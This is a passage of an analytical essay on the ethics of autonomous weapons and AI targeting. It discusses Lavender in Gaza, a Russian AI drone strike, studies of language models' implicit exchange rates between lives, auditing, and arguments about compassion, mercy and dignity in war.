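In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order issued within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The army acknowledged that it had changed its rules of engagement but said it had followed the law. This reporting supports what the officers said about civilian deaths. Their claims about the 20-second checks and the error rate rest mainly on their testimony, because no independent body has published an examination of the software or its records. Much of this dispute would have been easy to settle if Lavender had been an open rulebook.

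One officer told the Guardian they trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. Everyone there had lost people on 7 October, the officer said, and "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This is the advocates' argument about emotion, made by someone who had used the technology in war. The officer may have been right that a soldier in mourning would have chosen targets less accurately. But people in the same grieving army decided how many civilians each strike could kill and how carefully to check the names, so grief could still influence those decisions even though it didn't affect the software's scoring. Making the killing "easier" may also have removed a reason to hesitate, which is the danger Renic and Schwarz see in routine.

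### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

Lavender's recommendations went to a person, but the Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 apparently had no link to an operator. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published an investigation of the attack on 24 August. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) quotes the analyst Kateryna Bondar, who called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

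Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises how investigators think these drones work. An operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station. As it approaches, the software picks the exact target by looking for objects it has been trained to recognise, in this case propane tanks (fuel canisters in some accounts). The drone exploded against a wall before reaching the tanks, scattering shrapnel, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026).

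The evidence that the drone was autonomous is indirect but fairly strong. Meduza reports that it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers in the drones, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. But these findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

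The drone was unusually transparent, but only by accident. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that its computer was not encrypted and its object-recognition code was still readable. Investigators could see a list of the kinds of object the drone would attack, and the terrain images it used to navigate. But the list does not show how often the software mistakes something else for a propane tank, and people in Zaporizhzhia could not have read that list before the attack.

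The list is still informative because it raises a legal problem unrelated to the crash. Moffett (2026) argues in *Faster, not wiser* that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime, even though the civilians themselves were not the target. A canister that supplies an armoured unit may be a lawful target, but an identical one that supplies families with cooking gas usually is not, and a camera cannot show who uses the fuel.

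The strike is weaker evidence that machines judge worse than people. People chose the petrol station and the category, and a calm pilot with the same orders would have attacked the same place. But a pilot might have steered around the wall or turned away on seeing people run for shelter. According to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer. One strike cannot settle this disagreement because it doesn't show how often such drones kill civilians compared with piloted ones.

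Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that Ukraine had shot down a Russian AI drone that electronic jamming could not stop. Ukraine is testing its own self-targeting systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza. Resistance to jamming gives both sides a reason to remove the human operator, whether or not doing so protects civilians.

### How partiality gets into the software

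Any targeting system is partial in one respect, since it looks for the enemy's fighters and not its own side's. The law of war allows that. Partiality becomes a problem when the system protects some civilians less than others, which can happen without an explicit instruction to do so.

Training data can introduce bias. One of +972's sources said the team that trained Lavender had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers among its examples. Civil-defence workers rescue people from rubble, and the law protects them. A classifier trained on such examples will flag people who resemble rescuers as well as people who resemble fighters.

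Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this fault. Suppose a system marks 1,000 people, and reviewers who use the same loose definition confirm 900 of them. The army would call the system 90% accurate. But if 150 of those 900 are rescue workers protected by law, only 750 are lawful targets, and its true accuracy is 75%.

Commanders who want more targets can also widen the definition of a target by lowering the threshold score, and the people who bear the risk have no say in it. Imagine that 5,000 people score above 90, of whom 5% are civilians, and another 15,000 score between 70 and 90, of whom 40% are civilians. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 makes the list four times as long but raises the number of civilians on it from 250 to 6,250.

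The number of bystanders an army is willing to kill can matter even more than the accuracy of its classifier. Suppose an army strikes 100 people marked by a classifier, ten of them civilians marked by mistake. If each strike also kills 15 bystanders, 1,510 civilians die. (The limits reported in Gaza were maximums, so the real average may have been lower.) A perfect classifier would prevent ten of the strikes and save 160 people. Keeping the flawed classifier but allowing only five bystander deaths per strike would save 1,000, if the army could still carry out all the strikes.

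We can test such a limit for partiality by asking whether the army would keep it if the bystanders were its own citizens. Margalit and Walzer raise much the same question with their example of a captured kibbutz. An army that would accept 15 deaths in an enemy town but none in one of its own favours its own side, whether or not loyalty can justify that. It would still do so if software applied both limits consistently.

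### Why human checks fail

Armies often answer these worries by saying that a person approves each strike. But people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Both this bias and the complacency that Heller describes get worse when the person has little time and no separate source of information.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 of Lavender's names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the officer just checks that the target is male, human approval adds almost no protection, because the check can catch an error only when the system has marked a woman. If the system has confused a fighter with a man who now uses the fighter's old phone, the officer will see a man and approve the strike.

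Some of the fault lies in how armies organise the work. An officer who spends an hour on each name will fall behind one who spends 20 seconds, and commanders who want many targets may prefer the faster officer. Moffett reports that the US military's Maven Smart System has helped to generate more than 1,000 targets a day. Scrutinising each for an hour would require at least 125 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

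On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Moffett, it killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the school was still listed as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separated years earlier. Officials blamed the outdated data, not the technology. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the attack was probably a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

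Moffett sees Minab as a warning about speed. That is plausible, but the inquiry's finding does not prove that a slower process would have caught the mistake. The Americans who planned the Belgrade embassy bombing had plenty of time and still got the target wrong. A simple written rule might have helped at Minab, though. Software could block any strike on a building whose record nobody has checked against a recent image. Such a veto would correct a clerical error rather than an emotional one.

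### Do language models value lives equally?

A language model that recommends military plans could favour some civilians over others without anyone having chosen that. Drinkall lists US defence contracts for language models, including awards in July 2025 to Anthropic, Google and xAI for systems to help with planning and targeting. Moffett reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in their operation in Venezuela at the start of 2026. Neither account shows a model deciding whom to kill.

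Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested models by repeatedly making them choose between two outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries. From the choices they estimated how much value, or utility, a model placed on saving N people from each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The values of a and b can differ by country. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each additional life adds less value than the one before. To find an exchange rate, the researchers calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. For GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese above American. If someone asked it directly, its answer might be that it has no such preference.

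An American company's model gave American lives the lowest value, so simple bias toward the developer's own country cannot explain this. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models get their values from their training text.

The ratio of ten to one is also less reliable than it sounds, because small changes in a model's choices can produce large changes in the exchange rate. If a is the same for both countries, a ratio of ten means that their values of b differ by a × ln(10), or about 2.3a. Halving that difference would reduce the ratio to about three to one.

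Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries, using scales with and without a neutral option. The model ranked some countries above others when there was no neutral option, but chose "no preference" in every comparison when there was one. They concluded that the rankings were largely a product of the test, although they averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates.

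Their result is reassuring for a system that can return "no preference", but armies sometimes have to choose. An army with one air-defence battery and two villages to protect has to put the battery somewhere. A model that returns "no preference" when it can might still select the same village every time it is forced to choose. Designers could prevent this by requiring the model to report a tie and having people write a fair rule for breaking it.

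Other critics have pointed out that the original question asked which state of the world the model preferred. A model could interpret that as asking which news was more welcome rather than whom to save. Mazeika has since said that the exchange rates move much closer to one when models reason before answering. A planning tool would probably reason first, but a small drone might not have time.

Later tests have not found a ranking that holds everywhere. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, an October 2025 post by the blogger Arctotherium, used a similar method to test newer models on race and sex. Only one model, Grok 4 Fast, valued the groups roughly equally. But the test has many of the same weaknesses as the one it copied.

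*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' values change with the task they are doing. It collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, some made with no context and others made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' values stayed much the same, but exchange rates between outcomes typically changed by a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a ratio of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one. None of the tasks was military, so these results don't show how the same models would value lives when drafting a strike plan.

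The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, but asks which countries they trust and would like to see gain influence, not whose lives they would save. It also tests the models with reasoning turned off and leaves refusals out of the scores, so if a model refused most comparisons, its ranking would rest on the few it answered.

The studies show that a model can treat the same lives differently depending on how the question is worded. Impartiality requires treating like cases alike, so this inconsistency alone would disqualify the model from choosing between civilians without supervision. The studies give little support, however, to the claim that GPT-4o places a low value on Americans' lives in every setting.

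### Could auditors find and correct the bias?

Advocates can reply that biased software is easier to correct than biased soldiers. Leaders took about two months to give one brigade in Iraq the ethics training that Warner and colleagues studied, and some soldiers will have ignored it. Engineers who find a fault in a program can correct every copy with one update and test the new version on the cases the old one got wrong.

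There is some evidence that a model can be retrained to match a chosen set of preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the assembly's members were themselves language models, given profiles drawn from US census data. An army could use the same method to make a planning tool reflect the preferences of its own public, which may not be impartial. Many of the Americans whom Sagan and Valentino surveyed gave their own soldiers' lives far more weight than foreign civilians' lives. People still have to choose the standard before an audit can show how far the software departs from it.

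A faulty update spreads to every copy as quickly as a correction does, so auditors would have to test each new version before units used it. A drone without an antenna could not receive a correction after takeoff.

To find the faults described above, auditors would need access to much more than the code:

| What auditors need | What it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Target definitions and labelled training data | Rescue workers among the examples of fighters |
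| Limits on civilian deaths, with every change | Lower protection for some populations |
| A working copy, with the thresholds that units use | Higher error rates for some groups |
| Logs of recommendations, approvals and the time each took | Checks too quick to catch mistakes |
| Independent reports on whom each strike killed | Errors that the army's own tests missed |

A working copy of the software matters because small differences between groups take many tests to find. Suppose a classifier wrongly marks 1% of civilians in one ethnic group and 2% in another, which is twice the risk. Auditors would need to test it on about 2,300 civilians from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Investigators with only the wreckage of a few drones cannot do that unless they can get the software running again.

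Auditors would also need access to the version that the army uses. Researchers can test public versions of language models, but Drinkall does not claim that such tests predict how versions adapted for the military will behave. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that auditors would also need to test the army's version on the task it performs in war, with the same instructions and kinds of information that staff give it there.

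The people who approve strikes need testing too. Auditors could secretly add the files of known civilians to the list of proposed targets, block any attack on them, and count how many the officers reject. Airport security services test their screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. If officers approved 48 of 50 planted civilians, their army could no longer present human approval as a serious safeguard.

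All this depends on governments allowing independent inspections. An army could limit the risk to its secrets by admitting inspectors who promise confidentiality, as the Red Cross does when it visits prisoners of war, but no such agreement exists for targeting software. The parts are also hard to control. The Nvidia computers in the Russian drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Nvidia denies selling them in Russia but told The New York Times that it cannot track resold ones, according to The Insider. An army can therefore build such weapons without submitting to an audit.

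## What is lost when a weapon cannot feel compassion?

Even a drone that passed every audit would feel nothing for the people it attacked, and critics give several reasons why this matters. Human Rights Watch, in a report that Heller quotes, calls compassion "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus wants to preserve the chance of mercy for enemy soldiers, even those an attacker may legally kill. Others think soldiers need empathy to work out what a stranger is about to do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that a machine without moral judgement cannot resist an immoral order as a soldier might.

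### Does compassion protect civilians?

Peter Asaro argues that the law of war requires soldiers to apply compassion. Heller replies that the law protects civilians whatever a soldier feels, and does not require mercy to lawful targets. He is right about what the law demands, but it doesn't follow that compassion is irrelevant to obeying it, as he claims. A soldier who pities a prisoner is probably less likely to shoot him. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, defends autonomous weapons but suspects that human troops could not fully obey the law if they never showed mercy to their enemies.

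Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer, similarly argued in a 2025 essay on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that emotions produce empathy and caution, which restrain violence. She accepts that they also lead to revenge killings, but does not try to show which effect is larger. Heller thinks the harm done by anger and stress far outweighs the good done by compassion. He may be right, but although psychologists have counted how often frightened police officers shoot surrendering suspects, they have not counted how often soldiers spare people out of pity.

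Heller's comparison also leaves out killing that involves little anger. Renic and Schwarz quote the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who finds "cold violence" more disturbing than rage. When officials kill as a matter of routine, there is little anger for a machine to remove, and compassion may be one of the few things that could make someone stop.

An army can guard against anger without giving up compassion. If software can block an attack but not start one, it can stop a soldier from firing in anger and still leave the soldier free to hold fire out of pity. Compassion is lost only when the weapon selects its targets and nobody can call off the attack.

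Heller next replies that the objection belongs to an older kind of war, in which soldiers could see their enemies' eyes. He says that compassion is irrelevant to someone who drops bombs from 25,000 feet or fires a rocket at a target 50 miles away, and that a drone operator on another continent sees people as little more than moving smudges on a screen.

This is convincing for rockets but less so for drones. *War Classics*, a column in the magazine *The Past*, raises the question of how drone operators in Ukraine feel when they see a soldier's terror just before the drone hits. A good camera can give an operator a closer view of the victim than a rifleman would have. MacKenzie (2017) similarly argues, in a thesis on war literature and film, that the experience of killing now depends less on distance than on whether soldiers see the enemy as human. Neither source shows that operators spare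 people more often as a result.

The reply is weakest for the narrow missions that Arkin recommends, such as clearing rooms, because a soldier who enters a room sees the people in it.

In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) answers the point about distance differently. He says that even a bomber crew must decide to press the button, but nobody can reconsider once an autonomous weapon is on its way. He accepts that some existing weapons also leave very little chance to reconsider, and concludes that they are more troubling than people assume.

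Heller also says that compassion cannot prevent honest mistakes, which kill far more civilians than deliberate attacks do in the American figures he cites. He is mostly right about compassion, because a pilot who thinks a house is full of fighters has no reason to pity the family inside. At most, unease may lead him to look again.

### The soldier at Anzio

The best-known example of mercy in this debate comes from the fighting at Anzio, Italy, in the Second World War. *Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer, 1977) quotes the diary of Raleigh Trevelyan, a British soldier. One beautiful morning, a German in uniform wandered across the British line of fire like a sleepwalker, apparently enjoying the spring. One of the men, Viner, asked whether to shoot him. Trevelyan had to decide quickly, and told Viner to "just scare him away". Only Sergeant Chesteron objected, saying that the German's friends would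 now find out exactly where the British trenches were.

Heller describes the soldiers as debating what to do, but in the diary Trevelyan makes up his mind at once. That makes the case an example of moral intuition more than of careful reasoning.

The poet Robert Graves once saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German. In Spain, George Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers. Walzer calls such men "naked soldiers", after the German Graves saw. He thinks the law permitted killing them, because soldiers belong to a class of people trained and armed to fight, and that sparing them was a kindness beyond what duty required.

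May (2005), in *Killing Naked Soldiers*, argues more radically that the bathing soldier shows how hard it is to find a morally relevant line between people who fight and people who do not. He would keep the distinction but restrict the tactics of war much more than most people would.

Heller sides with the sergeant because the German had been trained to kill and, if the British let him live, "that is precisely what he will do later". The German might even have gone on to murder prisoners or Jews.

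This is too confident as a prediction about one soldier. If an army kills fewer people than it has soldiers, each soldier kills fewer than one person on average. Suppose 100,000 soldiers go on to kill 20,000 of their enemies. Shooting one of those soldiers at random would then save an average of 0.2 lives on the other side and end one. By this calculation, only someone who valued a comrade's life more than five times as highly as an enemy's would shoot. The calculation leaves out the value of winning, which was enormous in a war against Nazi Germany. But one man rarely decides a war, and this soldier might just as easily have surrendered the next week as murdered a prisoner.

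The sergeant's complaint is stronger because it concerns a particular danger. If the German reported the position and mortar fire followed, Trevelyan's men would suffer for his kindness. Walzer does not say whether that happened.

Zając bases his case against mercy on this transfer of risk. When Confederate troops fled Richmond across a bridge near the end of the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses S. Grant did not fire his artillery at them because he "had not the heart" to do it and hoped to capture them soon. Over the next week his men had to fight them again, in some of the most desperate combat of the war, while Grant worried that they would escape and become guerrillas. Grant had the authority to put his soldiers at risk and could see the wider military situation, but a private who spares an enemy usually has neither advantage. Zając therefore expects such mercy to do more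 harm than good on average, at least when the side showing it is fighting for a just cause.

Zając makes an exception for people forced to fight, especially children. In an example he takes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, a small unit was watching an Afghan village when a child of about six came to spot for the Taliban. The soldiers could shoot the child, or abandon their mission and risk an attack by a much larger force. They never seriously considered shooting the child. Zając thinks designers could handle many such cases with stricter rules of engagement, since a robot could recognise a child soldier partly by height.

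Robots could also make mercy less risky, because sparing an enemy puts no comrade in immediate danger if no friendly soldiers are nearby. A robot could then warn the enemy off or try to capture him. It could do this without feeling anything, by following a rule that already exists. The code that Francis Lieber drafted for the Union Army forbade firing on sentries "except to drive them in", which is much what Trevelyan did to the German.

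Walzer explains that such rules have not lasted because they favour the larger and better-equipped army, so the weaker side refuses to give up ambushes and sniping. An army of robots would often be the stronger side and could follow the rule even if its enemy did not, though it would have to accept some military disadvantage.

The rule would still miss most of Walzer's cases. A programmer might think of sentries, but probably not of a man holding up his trousers. Orwell was moved because he could no longer see a "Fascist", only someone like himself. No list of visible signs could cover every way this might happen.

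Leveringhaus says it can be better not to kill someone even when killing is permissible, though he does not claim that these men had a right to be spared. He says that replacing soldiers with machines removes the possibility of choosing not to kill. He accepts that a large enough reduction in casualties could justify this loss, but he thinks advocates have to prove that machines would achieve it. This is a reasonable way to weigh mercy against casualties. If autonomous weapons saved hundreds of civilians for each enemy soldier a human would have spared, it would be hard to reject them because they cannot show mercy.

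### Learning from the act

A soldier might also learn something from compassion that he did not know when he made his plan. MacIntosh attributes a view of this kind to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in which an action is partly a chance to learn about right and wrong. A person may set out to kill someone in the belief that justice requires it, then find that she cannot face doing it, and conclude that justice requires mercy instead. She now sees any death as worse than she had thought, even though she expects no more people to die than before.

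Walzer's most detailed case is that of Emilio Lussu, an Italian officer in the First World War who crept close to Austrian trenches that his side had attacked many times. The trenches had come to seem lifeless to him from a distance, but now he saw men drinking coffee. A young officer lit a cigarette, which made Lussu want one too. Lussu believed the war was justified and knew it was his duty to fire. But he reasoned that killing a man alone like this was murder, unlike leading a hundred men against another hundred. He did not shoot, and when he asked his corporal whether he would, the corporal also refused.

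MacIntosh says a commander should resist compassion she foresaw, but he makes an exception for actions that might teach someone something morally new. In those cases, he says, armies should keep the weapon recallable or build one that can learn. But someone who has killed before may already know how horrible it is. The possibility of learning more is not a reason to wait, because if it were, nobody could ever act. People can also learn afterwards, by visiting the scene, studying film of the attack and talking to witnesses and the victims' relatives.

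MacIntosh is right that a feeling does not become evidence just because it is strong. If a commander has already taken into account that she will feel sick when the bomb falls, she learns nothing from the sickness. But she can predict that she will feel compassion without predicting what it will make her notice. Lussu was an experienced officer and still did not foresee what he would think when he saw the cigarette. Armies would have the same trouble predicting in which attacks someone is likely to learn something.

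Learning from an attack afterwards is useful for the next one, but it requires someone to investigate and comes too late for the person killed.

MacIntosh also argues in favour of machines that killing can leave a soldier traumatised, or so hardened that he is more likely to do wrong in future. If a killing is truly necessary, MacIntosh would rather a machine did it, which would spare the soldier's conscience and could preserve his compassion for later decisions. The danger is that the people who order the killings would also be spared, and might order more of them.

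### Reading other people's intentions

Soldiers often have to guess what someone is about to do, and critics of autonomous weapons think empathy helps them. But empathy can mean either understanding what another person feels or intends, or caring about it. A torturer may understand his victim's fear very well without caring about it. Some machines might also recognise fear in a face without caring about the person, so the objection that they lack empathy is partly about accuracy, which engineers can test.

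Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, uses his own mistake to argue for human judgement. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. His platoon had been fighting for twenty hours and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, but his men fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly cost him his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

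He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting it make the decision. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers use context and social cues to work out which, whereas a computer only compares patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler places, such as the open sea.

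His own case supports advisory software better than it supports his claim about judgement. He and his men had the abilities he describes, and they still got it wrong. More compassion would not have helped, because everything they knew suggested they were looking at the enemy. He also goes beyond the evidence when he says that machines, by their nature, cannot replace human judgement in close combat. Telling a playing child from one planting a bomb is a matter of performance, and machines may get better at it.

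Ramos's account is more persuasive about what happened next. He knew at once that something had gone terribly wrong, and he took the blame. A machine could report the error just as quickly, but somebody else would have to take responsibility for it.

### Refusing criminal orders

Compassion matters in a different way when the soldier knows exactly whom he is about to kill. If an officer orders a platoon to shoot villagers, better sensors would not help, because the soldiers already know who their targets are. The villagers' best hope may be that somebody refuses.

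Heller replies that a machine could refuse criminal orders too. Engineers could program it never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian, whatever its commander ordered. It would refuse such an order every time, whereas soldiers often obey.

But someone has to be able to change the program. Heller says the rules could be fixed so that no operator or commander could override them, yet Arkin's design, which he cites in support, lets people change the stored laws of war with "two-key permission". This offers almost no protection against a government that holds both keys, though it offers good protection against one furious officer.

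A government could get around a machine's ban on killing civilians by widening the definition of a fighter, because the machine holds fire only when it classifies the target as a civilian. If officials set the software to classify every man in a district as a fighter, it would attack them all without breaking the ban. A soldier given the same definition could see that the man in front of him was an old farmer and refuse to shoot.

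Soldiers' refusals are less reliable than a coded rule but harder to remove all at once. Suppose an army sends 100 soldiers to carry out a massacre and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is over 99.99% (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰). In practice soldiers influence one another, which would lower that figure. One refusal may not save the villagers, but it creates a witness and may encourage others. A hundred machines running the same software will either all refuse or all obey. They are much safer than the soldiers, 90 of whom would be expected to shoot, as long as the coded rule is intact, but much more dangerous once someone has removed it.

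It would help if using the weapon required approval from someone outside the army, such as the manufacturer. National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* describes a dispute between AI developers and the Pentagon over who should have final authority over life-and-death decisions. But a government determined to commit a crime could find another supplier, and many people would not want a private company to have a veto over their country's defence. An international inspector would be more neutral, but governments might not agree to one.

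Heller's proposal is also limited to attacks on civilians. Zając notes that soldiers sometimes refuse orders because they think the whole war is wrong, and that their reluctance makes unjust wars and dictatorship harder to sustain. A machine that checked each target against the law of war would operate in a war of aggression just as it would in a war of self-defence.

### How often does restraint save lives?

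Heller argues that soldiers' compassion achieves little. He cites the Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which listed 20 places where people were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and infers that soldiers are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. He is probably right that obedience is more common, but the list isn't evidence for this because it counts killings and not the orders that soldiers refused. Nor is it evidence that machines would do better, since the governments and armed groups responsible for massacres are the ones most likely to remove code that makes a weapon refuse illegal orders.

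He also cites a figure that about 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy, and uses it to claim that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law allows it. But a soldier who fires in most battles may still spare a man in a bath. Walzer says none of the five soldiers in his examples was someone who never fired, so all of them could have belonged to the 90%.

Critics of autonomous weapons sometimes make the opposite mistake by citing an innate resistance to killing. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall reported that most front-line soldiers in the Second World War never fired their guns, which he attributed mainly to their civilian upbringing. May notes that some scholars dispute this finding. Even if it is correct, many of those soldiers could have been too frightened to fire. According to a review by Yerxa, the historian Joanna Bourke instead treats pleasure in killing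 as central to combat.

Restraint has saved lives in well-documented cases. Hugh Thompson put his helicopter between American troops and villagers at My Lai, and Scharre's unit spared the child. But nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. A decision not to shoot usually leaves no record, whereas killing a civilian leaves a body and perhaps leads to an investigation. Memoirs fill some of the gap, but they omit soldiers who were killed because they showed mercy, and survivors may prefer to write about the enemies they spared.

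Soldiers' readiness to resist crimes can change. After the ethics training in Iraq that Warner and colleagues studied, more soldiers said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian. They might not act on that intention, but the change suggests that an army has the option of strengthening soldiers' readiness to resist crimes instead of replacing the soldiers.

Drone units could provide better evidence, because they already film their attacks. An army could record each time an operator called off a lawful attack and why, then try to find out who the target was and what that person did next. A fair count would have to include both the civilians who survived because an operator hesitated and the enemies who were spared and later killed someone.

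## Is killing by machine wrong even when it follows the right rules?

Some critics think machines should never kill people, regardless of how many lives human soldiers spare. Heyns (2017) separates the worry that machines cannot obey the rules of distinction and proportionality from the worry that they should not have power over life and death even if they can obey both rules. A weapon that never hit a civilian and always recognised surrender would raise only the second worry. If it killed an enemy soldier, a lawful target, as quickly as a rifle would have, critics would have to explain how the killing wronged him, and whether killing by artillery, mines and drones wrongs people in the same way.

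### Dignity

Heyns thinks that killing by machine may violate the right to dignity as well as the right to life, even when the machine follows the right rules. Human Rights Watch's reason is that a machine cannot fully appreciate the value of a human life or what it means to lose one.

Leveringhaus is sceptical of the dignity argument, because appeals to dignity seldom settle hard moral questions. People invoke it both for and against physician-assisted suicide, for example. He tests the argument with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. A pilot who bombs civilians to frighten their government into surrender breaks this rule. Bombing a munitions factory and killing people who live nearby does not break it, because the attack would have worked just as well if nobody lived there. Someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians wrongs them just as the first pilot does, so using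 a machine makes no difference. Soldiers are a harder case, because they have no moral claim against being attacked in combat and their own states use them as instruments.

If dignity requires someone to consider each life just before ending it, it rules out mines, which their victims set off, and much artillery fire, because gunners may never see the people they kill. It does not rule out strikes by a drone operator who watches the target. Amanda Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, and she advises critics not to rely on dignity alone.

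Heller describes a more demanding view, that killing is acceptable only if the killer suffers psychologically and risks sacrifice. Killing by drone operators would then be unacceptable because they are in no physical danger, and so would killing by any sniper who feels no distress afterwards.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that even in war, whatever we do to a person must be aimed at him as a person. A soldier who checks whether a man is a fighter before shooting acknowledges that the man might have had a right to be left alone. When a robot chooses the target, nobody seems to have acknowledged this.

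But Sparrow acknowledges that the robot may be only a tool. An officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If respect between killer and victim is possible with those weapons, it is also possible when a commander launches a robot. He adds that the comparison may instead make people more uneasy about missiles and mines.

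Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because people understand it as contempt for the dead person's humanity. He thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill as similarly contemptuous. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty banning the weapons as evil in themselves.

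Skerker and colleagues object that weapons with that reputation, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, whereas autonomous weapons need not. The example of the corpse partly answers this objection, because an act can be disrespectful without hurting anyone. But nobody has to mutilate corpses to save lives, so if autonomous weapons prevented many civilian deaths, a convention against them would need a stronger justification than the one against mutilation.

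### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for reasons. They compare autonomous weapons to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Some sociopaths will always get into an army, but it would be disturbing if a government deliberately sent large numbers of them to fight its wars.

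One reply is that a machine can't act for the wrong reasons either. Skerker and colleagues point out that if most soldiers killed out of hatred, the objection would favour machines. Nobody objects that an artillery shell has no reasons, because the gunner has them. The objection therefore applies only to weapons that in some sense choose their victims.

An ordinary mine kills anyone who triggers it, while a "smart" one might spare children and kill only soldiers. Purves and colleagues accept the odd result that the smart mine faces an objection the ordinary one does not, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. They also accept that sparing civilians would be a moral improvement. They think it always counts against an autonomous weapon that it does not act for the right reasons, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this.

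### The contract between soldiers

Skerker and colleagues base their own objection on the moral equality of combatants, which they call a "martial contract". Soldiers who join up give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can reason morally and understand the value of life. A machine, they argue, cannot understand that value because it has no personal projects and no sense of its own mortality. The commander therefore cannot pass on the permission to attack to a machine, just as a surgeon cannot pass on a patient's consent to someone who has never studied medicine.

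This objection separates autonomous weapons from artillery and piloted drones better than the others do, because gunners and drone operators themselves act on the permission to kill. It also seems to count against mines, since nobody makes a judgment about the person who steps on one.

The account is weakest on what the contract contains, since no soldier has ever signed one. If it contains whatever soldiers would agree to, many might prefer a machine that always recognises surrender to a frightened recruit who may not. Skerker and colleagues also model soldiers as volunteers and leave aside the more complex argument about conscripts. They don't expect to persuade people who, like McMahan, reject the equality of combatants. They aim mainly to explain why people who accept it find killing by machine grotesque.

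The table shows how each objection applies to familiar weapons:

| Objection | Artillery | Anti-personnel mines | Piloted drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dignity (someone must consider each life) | Often applies | Applies | Mostly does not apply |
| Respect (as public convention defines it) | Depends on public attitudes | Depends, but many people are already uneasy | Depends on public attitudes |
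| Right reasons | Does not apply | Applies only to mines that choose victims | Does not apply |
| Martial contract | Does not apply | Probably applies | Does not apply |

### Has a person already decided?

Heller answers that a person does decide, but earlier, when programming the weapon. Schwarz and Renic (2025) dispute this in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. According to Heller's reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, they regard the results of such systems as inherently unpredictable. He responds that every weapon and every soldier makes errors, and that a dead civilian is no better off if the error was predictable.

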